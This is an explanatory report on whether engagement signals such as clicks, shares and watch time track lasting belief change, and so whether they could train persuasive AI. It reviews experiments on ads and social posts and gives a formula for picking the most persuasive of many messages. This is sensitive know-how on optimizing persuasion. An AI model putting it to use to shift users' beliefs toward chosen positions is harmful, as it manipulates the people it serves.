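# Engagement Metrics and Lasting Belief Change as Training Targets for Persuasive AI

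## What do clicks, watch time, replies and retention measure, and what counts as lasting belief change?

Engagement metrics measure what people do with content on a screen, such as whether they click on it, how long they watch it, and whether they reply to it or share it. Retention measures whether people return to a service over days, weeks or months. Social media and video companies use both to judge their products, and they use engagement in particular to train the software that decides what each user sees. Developers can train chatbots on the same signals.

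Persuasion is a change in what people believe or do that a message causes. Measuring it takes two groups of people and a questionnaire, plus a second questionnaire some weeks later to test whether the change lasts. A click takes a second and costs almost nothing to record. If a system trained on clicks and similar metrics also learned to change minds, persuasive AI would be cheap to build, and companies might build some of it by accident. If the system learned only attention capture, meaning how to get and hold people's time whether or not their beliefs change, training it to persuade would require separate data that takes longer to collect.

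In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Wei's ideal task has an agreed right answer and a check that takes seconds, can be run many times at once, correlates tightly with real quality, and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Lasting belief change fits this description poorly, much like a new diet, which anyone can propose but which takes years to test.

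Engagement metrics are quick to collect, work at scale and can be used to rank outputs. How closely they track an outcome depends on which outcome one wants to check. A click count measures almost perfectly whether people click, but it is only a proxy for whether they changed their minds. A proxy is a measured quantity that a system optimizes in place of the outcome that matters.

### How a system learns from engagement

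Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. The usual name for this is engagement-based ranking. It runs as a loop:

1. The system shows a user something, such as a post, a video or a chatbot's answer.
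2. It logs what the user does next, including nothing at all.
3. A model trains on the logs until it can predict, from a user's history and a new item, how likely that user is to take each kind of action.
4. The system scores the available items with those predictions and shows the ones that score highest. The user's responses go into the log, and the loop starts again.

The code that X (2026) has published for its "For You" feed makes the third and fourth steps concrete. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, reads the user's recent history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it then estimates the probability of fifteen actions. Eleven are welcome or neutral: like, reply, repost, quote, click, profile click, video view, photo expansion, share, dwell (pausing on the post) and following the author. The other four are "not interested", block,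 mute and report. A simple sum turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Unwelcome actions such as blocking carry negative weights. X has removed every hand-built rule for judging a post's relevance, so the ranking model learns almost entirely from past engagement.

The weight given to each kind of engagement strongly affects which posts rank highest. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reports that in 2023, a file in the published code of Twitter (now X) gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. Counting only those three actions, the post scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.114. A second post with chances of 2%, 0.5% and 2% scores 0.01 + 0.005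 + 0.54 = 0.555, so it ranks far above the first even though the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it.

A user's beliefs can affect the score only by changing the odds of some action on the list, because the sum has no term for belief.

With a chatbot, the candidates are possible answers, and the logged response might be another message from the user, a thumbs-up or a visit the next day. Developers often train a reward model to predict this feedback, then use it to select another model's outputs or to train that model. Unlike a feed ranker, which can choose only among things people have already posted, a chatbot can learn to write whatever text raises the score.

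Retention usually affects ranking indirectly, through decisions about which changes to the ranking formula a company keeps. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the numbers inside the formula, which are predictions about single items, from the numbers companies use to make those decisions. Engineers typically test a change for one or two weeks. Teams are also responsible for meeting goals over six to twelve months, which they measure against a group of users who never received the new features. Companies would like to know which weights on clicks and replies bring the most people back in the long run, but they have no agreed way to find out. Experiments must be large and long, and in ordinary usage data the effect of an item is hard to separate from differences between the people who saw it.

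Session length, engagement and return visits matter commercially because they are proxies for the attention that companies sell to advertisers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has pointed out.

### What lies behind each signal

| Signal | What the person does | When it arrives | Who produces it | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Opens a link or expands a post | Seconds | Many users, some far more than others | Interest, curiosity, doubt, a misleading headline |
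| Watch or dwell time | Stays on the item | Seconds to hours | Everyone who sees the item | Absorption, disgust, slow reading, a phone left playing |
| Reply or comment | Writes something | Minutes to days | A small, active minority | Agreement, anger, a question, a correction |
| Share | Passes the item to others | Minutes to days | A small, active minority | Belief, loyalty to a group, a joke, a warning |
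| Return visit | Opens the service again | Days to months | Every user, counted person by person | Satisfaction, habit, boredom, friends who use it |

A click on an article shows at most that the person was willing to find out more. People click before they read the article, prompted by the headline, the picture or the first line, so a click cannot be evidence that the article convinced anyone.

Watch and dwell time are recorded without users pressing anything, so they also cover the majority who rarely press anything. But people also look at things they don't like. *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 code, says it is good that dwell predictions appear to be absent from the formula, because optimizing for them amplifies trashy material that people can't help "rubbernecking". As of 2026, X's list includes dwell.

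Platform staff in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally found that actions with more effort or intent behind them, such as a long comment or a bookmark, better predicted whether someone would stay with the service. But effort doesn't indicate agreement, since people also write comments on posts they oppose. Replies to a chatbot are an even weaker sign of approval, because replying is how people use the product. Users who get a wrong answer will often write back to complain.

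A like suggests approval but doesn't show what the person approved of. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, who might be responding to the ceremony, the artist or the dress. They also report that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for the majority of engagement, so a system that learns from raw counts learns mostly from its heaviest users.

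Retention measures whether a person returns over a period, so it can't be attributed to any single item. Someone who opened an app on thirty days in a row saw thousands of posts, and may have come for a family group chat.

### Sharing and believing

A share looks more like evidence of persuasion than the other signals do, because people put their names to what they pass on and presumably believe it. Experiments have directly tested whether they do.

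In March 2020, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 853 American users of Facebook or Twitter fifteen true and fifteen false headlines about the coronavirus (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, 2020). They asked one randomly assigned group whether each headline was accurate and the other whether they would consider sharing it. The difference between responses to true and false headlines was 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) for accuracy judgments but only 0.12 for willingness to share. For the false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share than rated them accurate. Because the groups were random, they should have held similar beliefs, so at least some people in the sharing group must have been willing to share headlines they would have called false.

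These were stated intentions, and people may behave differently with a real audience. The researchers cite earlier evidence that headlines people say they would share get more shares on Twitter.

The gap also appears with political news. In their review *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) report that a story's truth predicts whether people judge it accurate far better than its agreement with their party does, but that party agreement better predicts whether they choose to share it.

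Pennycook and Rand explain the gap by inattention, and they have a small model of it. The value that a person expects from sharing item *x* is

U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

F(x) records whether the item is false, and each C(x) is some other quality, such as humor or political fit. The β terms are the person's preferences, and β₁ is how much they dislike sharing falsehoods. Each *a* is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality and 0 if not, and nobody can think about all of them at once. Someone who cares a lot about truth (a large β₁) may still share a false story because they weren't thinking about whether it was true (a₁ = 0).

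A rival explanation is that people know the story is false and share it anyway, to provoke or to amuse. If so, reminding them about accuracy should make no difference, whereas it should help people who simply weren't thinking about it. In twenty experiments with 26,863 American participants, such reminders increased the difference between the sharing of true and false headlines by 72%. They reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible, but did not change how much people said they cared about sharing only accurate news. These results favor inattention as the explanation for the average participant, though Pennycook and Rand cannot tell whether their samples included the few people who spread misinformation in bulk. If they are right, a platform's share counts can change considerably without anyone changing their opinion of the headlines.

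Other motives affect sharing in a similar way. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* found in a survey experiment that respondents preferred to share news that suited their own party, especially when they imagined an audience from their own side. *Good news or bad news?* found that whether a headline was true made no significant difference to high school students' willingness to share it, but a cheerful tone made them more willing.

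Belief still has some effect on sharing. The Chinese readers in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* were less willing to share a debunked claim when they had correctly marked it as false. But they judged whether the claim was true just before saying whether they would share it, so the first question may itself have prompted them to think about accuracy.

Many people share articles on social media without reading them. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had forwarded about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Sundar told Penn State that he had assumed people who share something are "supporting or even championing the content". Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere, but only the headline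 or the friend who posted it could have persuaded the rest.

### Opening a post and endorsing it

A share is poor evidence that a person believes a particular headline, but much better evidence of which side that person is on. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, compared shares and likes with clicks on the same posts. They built a working copy of a social media feed with real posts by politicians, in equal numbers from very left to very right. Each post broke off after about 100 characters with a "Read more" button. About 4,500 people, in one British study and three American ones, had two minutes to scroll and could press "Read more", "Like" or "Share". The software shuffled the posts for each person and assigned the displayed like counts at random, so neither could favor one side.

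Barrie and colleagues call the "Read more" click "attention" and reserve "engagement" for likes and shares, but this report uses "engagement metrics" for all three. They estimated that for each standard deviation further right a person was on the left–right scale, the odds of opening a right-leaning post, relative to a left-leaning one, were about 8% higher, while the odds of liking or sharing it were about 90% higher.

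Likes and shares followed ideology more closely than clicks did in all four studies, but the size of the gap varied. In the American sample that the researchers matched to the population on age, sex and party, the same step to the right more than tripled the odds of a like and the odds of a share. The gap was smaller in a sample that a survey firm recruited through broken web links, and people in that sample failed attention checks more often.

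Barrie and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to real platforms. Names, pictures and replies make the politics of real posts plainer, so people might avoid opening the other side's posts more than they did in the study. A click may also reflect curiosity about who wrote the post. The main analysis covers only the roughly 3,300 people who pressed something.

A system trained on clicks is rewarded for raising curiosity, fairly evenly across political lines, while one trained on likes and shares is rewarded for finding people who already agree. Neither reward distinguishes readers whom the post persuaded from readers who already held its view. People's self-placement on a left–right scale is unlikely to have changed in two minutes of scrolling, so the likes in this study mostly reflected opinions they already held.

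### Measuring a change of belief

From here on, belief change means the difference a message causes in a stated belief or attitude, measured against a comparison group that did not receive the message. Durable belief change is belief change that is still detectable at a later follow-up. The term means little unless the delay is given, because an effect detected after three days is a different finding from one detected after three months. Behavior change is a difference the message causes in what people do away from it, such as donating, signing or voting.

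The comparison group accounts for opinion changes that the message didn't cause, such as when people hear the news or think harder about a question because someone asked it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the message arrives, including in ways nobody thought to measure. A scale from 0 to 100 records partial changes in opinion that a yes-or-no question would miss.

Suppose a chatbot argues for a congestion charge in a city (the numbers here are invented). Two thousand residents rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100. A random half then talk with the chatbot about the charge, and the other half talk with it about cooking. Everyone rates their support again right afterward and a month later, and everyone gets a link to a petition in favor of the charge.

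| | Talked about the charge | Talked about cooking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support before | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Support straight after | 57 | 50 | 7 |
| Support one month later | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Signed the petition | 6.2% | 5.0% | 1.2 percentage points |

The first group rose by nine points and the cooking group, which heard no argument, rose by two, so the argument changed belief by seven points. A month later the change was three points, which a careful researcher would report as durable belief change at one month.

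The precision of these estimates depends on how many people answered. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the seven-point difference is about 2.2 points either way, so the difference is clearly above zero. If only 600 people from each group answer a month later, the margin on the three-point difference is 2.8 points, so that difference is barely distinguishable from zero. The three-point estimate also assumes that the people who dropped out were alike in both groups. It would be too high if residents who disliked the chatbot's argument were more likely to ignore the follow-up. The margin on the petition result is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the effect itself, so two thousand people were too few to show whether the conversation changed what anyone did.

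Small effects take large experiments to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a feed's ranking typically shift broad attitudes, such as polarization or well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On the congestion scale, 0.05 standard deviations is 1.25 points. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, compared with about 63 for an effect ten times as large.

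Lasting belief change also differs from engagement in a way that affects training. A click can be recorded for one person and one item, but the seven-point effect is an average across the group, because no one can observe what a given resident would have answered without the conversation. Two thousand impressions in a feed yield two thousand labeled examples of clicking or not clicking, while the congestion experiment, with as many people and a month of waiting, yields one reasonably good estimate for one message. A developer could instead use each resident's before-and-after difference as a label, but would then be training partly on the two points of change that the chatbot did not cause.

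When asked about their beliefs, people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Measuring behavior avoids some of this problem. Pennycook and Rand describe a Twitter experiment on users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two highly partisan right-wing sites, and who did not know they were in a study. The researchers sent each user a private message asking how accurate they thought one neutral headline was. They picked the date of each message at random, so users who had not yet received one served as the comparison group. In the 24 hours after the message, users shared news from more trustworthy sources. The experiment was too small to test for longer effects, so it is evidence only of a change in behavior over one day.

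That experiment also shows that the same act can be an engagement metric for one message and a later effect of another. A retweet is an engagement metric for the tweet being shared. Here the treatment was a private message, which led people to retweet other things afterward. An engagement metric for the message itself would have been the number of replies it drew, and very few people replied.

### Directed persuasion and undirected influence

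Directed persuasion moves people toward a position that the persuader chose beforehand. The congestion chatbot is an example, because someone decided in advance that support should go up and the experiment tested whether it did. Undirected influence is change in belief that a system causes without anyone having set a position as its goal.

A feed that ranks by predicted shares could exert a lot of undirected influence. People share some false headlines that they would not call accurate if asked, so the model ranks those headlines higher and more users see them. Pennycook and Rand note in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* that seeing misinformation can increase belief in it afterward. Beliefs would then shift in a direction that depends on what happened to spread, even if nobody at the company wanted or noticed the shift.

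Directed persuasion and undirected influence need different tests. Directed persuasion aims to move people in a particular direction on a known scale, so the natural measure is a difference between group averages. Undirected influence may push people in opposite directions. If a feed moved half its users up five points on some question and the other half down five, a researcher who looked only at averages would find no effect. To detect this kind of influence, researchers have to look at subgroups or at the spread of answers, and they have to guess beforehand which topics to test.

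A developer who wants directed persuasion can reward a system for moving people toward a chosen position, which requires measuring belief. A reward for engagement doesn't specify a position, so any consistent push in one direction has to come from elsewhere, such as from the person who supplies the messages. For example, a campaign can write a thousand advertisements for the same candidate and keep running the ones that get the most clicks. The campaign has then chosen the direction before training starts, and it only needs clicks to identify the more persuasive advertisements. This works if the advertisements that people click on most are also the ones that change the most minds.

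## Do the messages that get the most engagement also change the most minds?

A campaign could find out by counting the clicks, shares or views each of its advertisements gets, running a randomized experiment to measure how far each one changes minds, and checking whether the two rankings agree. Few researchers have done anything like this. Studies that measure both mostly find that engagement predicts persuasion poorly, though the relationship ranges from negative to positive depending on what makes people engage. In all the main experiments, researchers questioned people within minutes of showing them a message, so the results don't show whether changes in belief lasted.

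### Popular ads and purchase intent

In *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads*, Tucker (2014) compared 396 video ads from 2010 that were still on YouTube, all for consumer goods such as snacks, clothes and electronics. The measurement company Visible Measures supplied each ad's view count, which ranged from 57 to almost 38 million. To measure persuasiveness, Tucker collected 24,367 responses, about 60 per ad, from people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each ad, a random half of the participants watched it and the other half watched an ad for something else. Everyone then rated how likely they were to buy the product in the ad being tested.

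Participants couldn't skip the ad, and they didn't see its view count or comments. This gives a cleaner measure of the ad's effect, because a high view count might impress people by itself, and people who choose to watch an ad may already like the product. But it also removes the influence of a friend's recommendation, which is how many people come across a viral ad. Tucker retested 30 of the ads, asking participants to imagine that a friend had sent the link. The results didn't differ significantly, but imagining a recommendation may not have the same effect as getting one.

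Seeing an ad raised the share of people who said they were likely to buy the product by 6.6 percentage points on average. The effect was roughly 7.7 points for the less-viewed half of the ads and 5.5 points for the more-viewed half. Tucker estimated that ads were about 10% less persuasive for every million views they had.

A less persuasive ad can still persuade more people if enough of them see it. Tucker multiplied persuasiveness by views and found that total persuasion stopped growing at three to four million views, which only 6% of the ads reached. Tucker describes this calculation as very rough. The average ad had about 780,000 views, so the estimate depends heavily on a small number of widely viewed ads. The 10% loss in persuasiveness per million views also cannot hold at every view count, because a linear decline would leave an ad with ten million views persuading no one.

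The pattern is only narrowly statistically significant, since the estimated effect of views, on a logarithmic scale, is about twice its standard error. But it holds in many checks. It appears for opinions of the brand as well as for purchase intent. It also remains after Tucker drops everyone who had seen or heard of the ad before, which rules out the explanation that the popular ads had already persuaded everyone they could. Because advertisers can pay for views, Tucker also repeated the analysis using views of copies that someone other than the advertiser had posted, and the result was similar but less certain.

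The experiment can't show which ads worked. With about 30 people in each group, the margin of error on a single ad's effect is around 25 percentage points, almost four times the average effect. Cutting that margin to five points would take nearly 750 people in each group, or close to 600,000 participants for the whole set of ads.

### When the part people share is also the argument

Some popular ads were still persuasive, and this seems to have depended on what made them popular. Participants rated how funny, outrageous and visually appealing the ads were. When Tucker modeled views, comments and purchase intent together, outrageous and funny ads both got more views, but outrageous ads persuaded less while funny ads, if anything, persuaded more. Visually appealing ads persuaded more but didn't get more views. Tucker speculates that humor is easier than outrage to link to the ad's message about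 the product.

Comments were a better sign of persuasiveness than views. Among ads with the same number of views, those with more comments were more persuasive. In the 41% of campaigns where at least one of the top five comments named the product, Tucker found no significant loss of persuasiveness as views rose, while the other campaigns showed a clear loss. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, because both estimates have wide margins of error.

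In *Valuable Virality* (2017), Akpinar and Berger tested a more specific explanation by comparing informative ads, which describe a product's features, with emotional ones, which rely on drama, mood or music. In a sample of 240 real online ads, people shared the emotional ones more. That sample had no measure of persuasion, so they also ran three experiments with students.

The second experiment is the most useful because it kept the videos the same and changed the product they advertised. In one video, "Foam City", soap suds fill the streets of a downtown. In another, "Human Slingshot", people ride a raft down a giant slide and a bungee cord catapults them into a lake. Some participants saw each video as an ad for a made-up brand of hand soap, and others saw it as an ad for swimwear, with only the slogan at the end changed. Each video was therefore closely related to the product for some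 viewers and unrelated for others. A third group saw informative ads for the same products.

Each of the 140 students rated a brand on a seven-point scale, watched one ad for it, and then started an online chat with a stranger who was really working for the researchers. The students could introduce themselves with or without passing on a link to the ad. After the chat, they rated the brand again.

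| Type of ad | Shared the link | Change in brand rating |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, product central to the story | 70% | +0.96 |
| Emotional, product unrelated to the story | 68% | +0.01 |
| Informative | 48% | +0.66 |

People shared the two types of emotional ad equally often, although one type improved the brand's rating by almost a point and the other had no effect on it. A system trained on shares would not learn to favor the type that worked. It would also rank the ineffective emotional ads above the informative ones, which did persuade people.

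In the successful ads, unlike the others, the entertaining part also gives people a reason to like the product. Akpinar and Berger give the example of "Will It Blend?", a series of videos in which a blender shreds things like an iPhone. It is hard to describe the videos to a friend without mentioning how powerful the blender is. The company's sales rose 43% in the year the campaign came out, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that came from the videos. In the third experiment, with 149 students, participants found the emotional ads less manipulative when the product was part of the story, and felt they had learned more about the brand. Both differences were at the edge of statistical significance.

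Ads like this are uncommon. In the sample of real ads, only about 20% of the emotional ones made the brand highly integral to the story, and the brand tended to matter less the more emotional the ad was. This may help explain why the two studies seem to disagree. An ad can be both popular and persuasive, but if most popular ads attract viewers with something unrelated to the product, view counts across a large set of ads will still be a poor sign of persuasion.

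The experiments were small, with only two emotional videos and fewer than 50 people in each group. They also used fictitious brands, and people's opinion of a soap they have just heard of is much easier to change than their opinion about immigration.

### Comments that attract clicks and lose supporters

Comments on a product ad may well be about the product, but comments on a political post are often objections. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organization, and first advertised its posts to about 131,000 Facebook users. About 1.3% of users in conservative areas commented, compared with 0.8% in progressive areas. Supportive comments stayed at around 0.3% everywhere, so the additional comments in conservative areas were mostly objections. Likes and other reactions were more common in progressive areas, at 10% compared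 with 7.5% in conservative areas. Measuring the campaign by comments would therefore make it look more successful in conservative areas, even though people there liked it less than people in progressive areas did.

The researchers then tested how those comments affect later readers. In March and April 2025, they showed posts about environmental justice to 1,054,015 Facebook users, randomly split into four groups. One group saw posts with no comments. The other three could open a comment section containing two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each. Real users had written all of these comments during the first campaign. Software immediately hid any new comments so that they wouldn't affect the results.

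Facebook doesn't reveal what its users believe, so Donati and Song ran a second experiment on Prolific, a service that recruits people for online studies. They recruited about 5,000 Americans and analyzed the 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished the survey. Participants looked at three posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or no comments. They then answered questions about racial issues and the organization, and decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give to it if they won.

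| Compared with no comments | Supportive comments | Opposing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: reactions, comments and shares | No significant change | Up 45% |
| Facebook: clicks on the link | No significant change | Up 15% |
| Survey: time spent on the posts | Up about 40% | Up about 40% |
| Survey: attitudes toward the organization and its issues | No significant change | Down 0.13 standard deviations |
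| Survey: share of people donating | No significant change | Down 7.5% |

The opposing comments would look like a success on Facebook's dashboard, where they also cut the advertising cost of each reaction, comment or share from about $69 to $36. But in the survey, the same kind of comments lowered support for the organization, and the share of people who chose to donate fell from 73% to about 67.5%. Donati and Song add in a summary for ProMarket that the average donation also fell. The winners' money went to the organization, so this is a change in behavior as well as in stated opinion. Newsletter sign-ups didn't change.

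The two halves of the table describe different people in different situations. The Facebook users were scrolling past an ad, and only about 3 in 1,000 expanded it to see the comments. The survey participants were paid to look at the posts, with the comments already visible. The experiments therefore show that the same change to a post can raise clicks in one population and reduce support in another, but not that the people who clicked were the ones who lost sympathy. On Facebook, the extra reactions and comments were mostly supportive, perhaps because people who agreed with the post wanted to answer its critics.

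Donati and Song measured only one engagement metric, viewing time, in the same people whose attitudes they measured. Both kinds of comment kept participants on the posts for 25 to 28 seconds longer than the usual 64 seconds, but only the opposing comments changed their attitudes. Nobody could have told the harmless comments from the damaging ones by viewing time alone.

The large percentages on Facebook also come from small counts. Only 0.020% of users who saw no comments reacted to, commented on or shared the post. In groups of about 264,000 people, the 45% increase means about 77 interactions instead of 53. The result for link clicks is more reliable because the counts are larger, at about 690 instead of 600. But actual visits to the organization's website, which the researchers could measure only roughly, didn't differ significantly between users who saw supportive comments and those who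 saw opposing ones.

The net effect on the organization's donations is uncertain. If 15% more people click and each is 7.5% less likely to give, total donations would rise by about 6%. This assumes the additional visitors are as generous as the usual ones. Donati and Song doubt that they are, because the opposing comments increased clicks most in conservative areas.

The most engaging version of the post moved opinion more than the other versions did, but toward the commenters' view and away from the organization's. For Color of Change, which wanted directed persuasion, that version was counterproductive. A feed that ranks by engagement would tend to promote posts with opposing comments because they get more clicks. If Facebook users respond to the comments as the survey participants did, the feed would exert undirected influence against the positions those posts were written to support.

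### Clickbait and campaign ads

Clickbait headlines are written to get engagement, so they are a natural place to look for side effects on belief. In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019), Munger and colleagues studied headlines that play on party loyalty. Participants read the same CNN Money article about a jobs report under one of four headlines. The plain headlines said that Trump's economic policies were or were not working. The clickbait ones added a taunt, such as "Democrats won't like this economic news". A fifth group read a story about sports.

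The researchers ran the experiment on 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk and 1,303 people recruited through a deliberately eye-catching Facebook ad. The second group had clicked on the ad, so they were more like the usual audience for clickbait. Afterward, participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party and how much they trusted the media, and answered questions about facts in the article. The clickbait wording had no detectable effect on their ratings or answers.

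The experiment was at least sensitive enough to detect a different effect of the headlines. In the Mechanical Turk sample, headlines favorable to Trump, with or without a taunt, made Republicans warmer toward their party and independents cooler toward it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

A more serious problem for studying engagement is that the clickbait headlines were meant to be more engaging than the plain ones but weren't. Before reading the article, many participants had chosen which of several headlines they would most like to read, and they picked the clickbait versions slightly less often. Munger and colleagues suggest that a bare headline, without the picture and source shown on social media, may have looked too obviously low in quality. The results are evidence that clickbait phrasing by itself has little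 effect on attitudes, but they don't compare messages with high and low engagement. In addition, 31% of the Facebook sample dropped out when they had to open the article, and the people who stayed may have been less susceptible to clickbait than those who left.

Munger and colleagues also pass on an account from the Washington Post, whose editors reportedly found that the headlines with the most clicks reduced the site's total traffic. Those headlines put off the readers most likely to read a second or third article. If that is right, clicks can be a poor guide even to other kinds of engagement.

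Another difficulty is that many campaign ads may not persuade anyone. In *No Better Than Soup?*, Barrett and McGregor (2025) ran a survey experiment with Facebook ads from the 2020 Biden and Trump campaigns. Some ads aimed to change opinions, and others to raise money or collect email addresses. They found no detectable effects on either the persuasive or the practical measures. If every ad in a set has almost no effect on opinion, engagement metrics can't be used to identify persuasive ones.

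### How strong the relationship is

The most direct claim about whether engagement and persuasion are correlated in political messages comes from professional ad makers. In 2018, a group of progressive strategists at Harmony Labs, a nonprofit that studies media influence, made and tested a series of Facebook videos under the name Meme Factory. Nathaniel Lubin, who helped design the tests and had run digital marketing for Barack Obama's campaign, described them in a Campaigns & Elections interview, *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* The team measured engagement mainly by the time people spent on a video, along with shares and other interactions, and persuasion by comparing people who watched a video with people who watched something neutral. Lubin concluded that "engagement and persuasion really are uncorrelated", and that the best videos overall were neither the most engaging nor the most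 persuasive.

*Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* reports no correlation between engagement and persuasion across 18 videos, but gives no coefficient. Coffman wrote it for Swayable, the company that ran the persuasion tests and sells such tests to advertisers. Eighteen videos are too few to show that there is no correlation. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.47 to 0.47, and any error in measuring how persuasive each video was would have pushed the measured correlation toward zero.

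The best guess from these studies is that the correlation across messages between engagement and persuasion per viewer is close to zero, and slightly negative for views of consumer ads. Most of these experiments required people to look at the message, so they leave out the simplest benefit of engagement, which is getting people to watch at all. Lubin's team chose viewing time as their main metric because a message can't persuade people who don't watch it.

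How much the relationship between engagement and persuasion varies probably matters more than its average. Comments were associated with persuasion on the product ads Tucker studied, but comments on the racial justice posts were mostly objections. Ads that worked and ads that didn't were shared equally. Humor seems to attract viewers without putting them off the product, while outrage attracts them but also puts them off. Lubin expected a closer relationship for some brands, where people who engage more deeply might also come away with a better opinion. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a correlation found for one kind of content or engagement holds for another.

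All of this rests on very little evidence. Only Tucker compared hundreds of messages, and those were 2010 ads for familiar consumer goods. Akpinar and Berger's experiments used two emotional videos, Donati and Song changed the comments under posts from a single organization, and Munger and colleagues changed a few words above one article. None of these researchers followed up with participants weeks later, so a message that gets a lot of engagement might still be easier to remember and have more effect in the long run, or its effect might fade faster. A campaign that keeps running its most-clicked ads risks choosing less persuasive ones unless it has compared clicks with persuasion on its own material.

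## How closely must a fast signal track belief change to be worth training on?

A weak signal can still be useful if it is cheap enough. Clicks cost much less to collect than measurements of belief, so a campaign might do better to pick the best of a thousand advertisements by clicks than the best of a dozen by survey. Which method works better depends on how closely clicks track persuasion, and under simple assumptions there is an exact formula for the comparison.

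### Picking the best of many messages

Suppose a campaign has *n* candidate messages, each with an engagement score and a persuasiveness, meaning the average belief change the message causes per viewer. Across the messages, persuasiveness has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of *r* with engagement. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and each step up in engagement goes with the same average change in persuasiveness, however high engagement already is.

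The campaign runs the message with the most engagement. Its expected gain in persuasion, compared with a message picked at random, takes three steps to work out:

1. The most engaging of *n* messages is on average *m(n)* standard deviations above the mean for engagement, where *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. A message that is *z* standard deviations above the mean for engagement is on average *r* × *z* standard deviations above the mean for persuasiveness.
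3. Each standard deviation of persuasiveness is worth σ points of belief change.

expected gain = *r* × σ × *m(n)*

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) credits the result to David and Galambos. *m(n)* has no simple exact expression, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a close estimate, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for a thousand messages.

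If σ is 1 percentage point and *r* is 0.1, the most engaging of 1,000 messages gains 0.1 × 1 × 3.24, or about 0.32 points. Suppose the campaign instead runs a noisy survey on 12 of the messages, and the results correlate 0.5 with the messages' true effects. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the expected maximum of 12 draws as 1.63, so the top-scoring message gains 0.5 × 1 × 1.63, or about 0.81 points. To do as well, engagement would need a correlation of 0.81 ÷ 3.24, or about 0.25.

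| Correlation with persuasiveness | Best of 12 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

Adding candidates helps less and less, because *m(n)* grows no faster than the square root of 2 ln *n*. With a correlation of 0.1, a campaign would need more than a quadrillion messages to match the survey of 12. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used the same kind of model to study why the cost of developing a new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became far cheaper. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screening test and results in patients can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds screened.

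The survey in the example needs about 830 people per message, or 10,000 in all, to reach a correlation of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. It also needs a comparison group, which the messages can share. Spreading those 10,000 people over all 1,000 messages would leave ten per message. The survey's correlation with the truth would then drop to about 0.06 and the gain to 0.2 points, which is less than engagement achieves with a correlation of 0.1. A reward model trained on measured belief change could score thousands of new messages without a new survey, and the formula would then use that model's correlation.

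The campaign could also use both measures. If it picks the 12 most engaging of 1,000 messages and surveys people about those, the expected gain at *r* = 0.1 is about 1.07 points, more than either method achieves alone.

If the goal is durable belief change, the survey loses some of its advantage. Suppose a message's true effect right afterward correlates 0.7 with its true effect a month later (an invented figure). A survey taken right afterward would then correlate 0.35 with the effect a month later, and engagement would break even at a correlation of about 0.18.

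When *r* is negative, choosing by engagement is worse than choosing at random, and a larger pool of candidates makes the loss bigger. Tucker's result for views of video ads was slightly negative. A campaign that knew its correlation was negative could pick the least engaging messages, but it can't learn the sign without measuring persuasion. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero with 80% power takes about 120 messages if the campaign knows each message's true effect. With the noisy survey, it takes about 500 messages and more than 400,000 participants.

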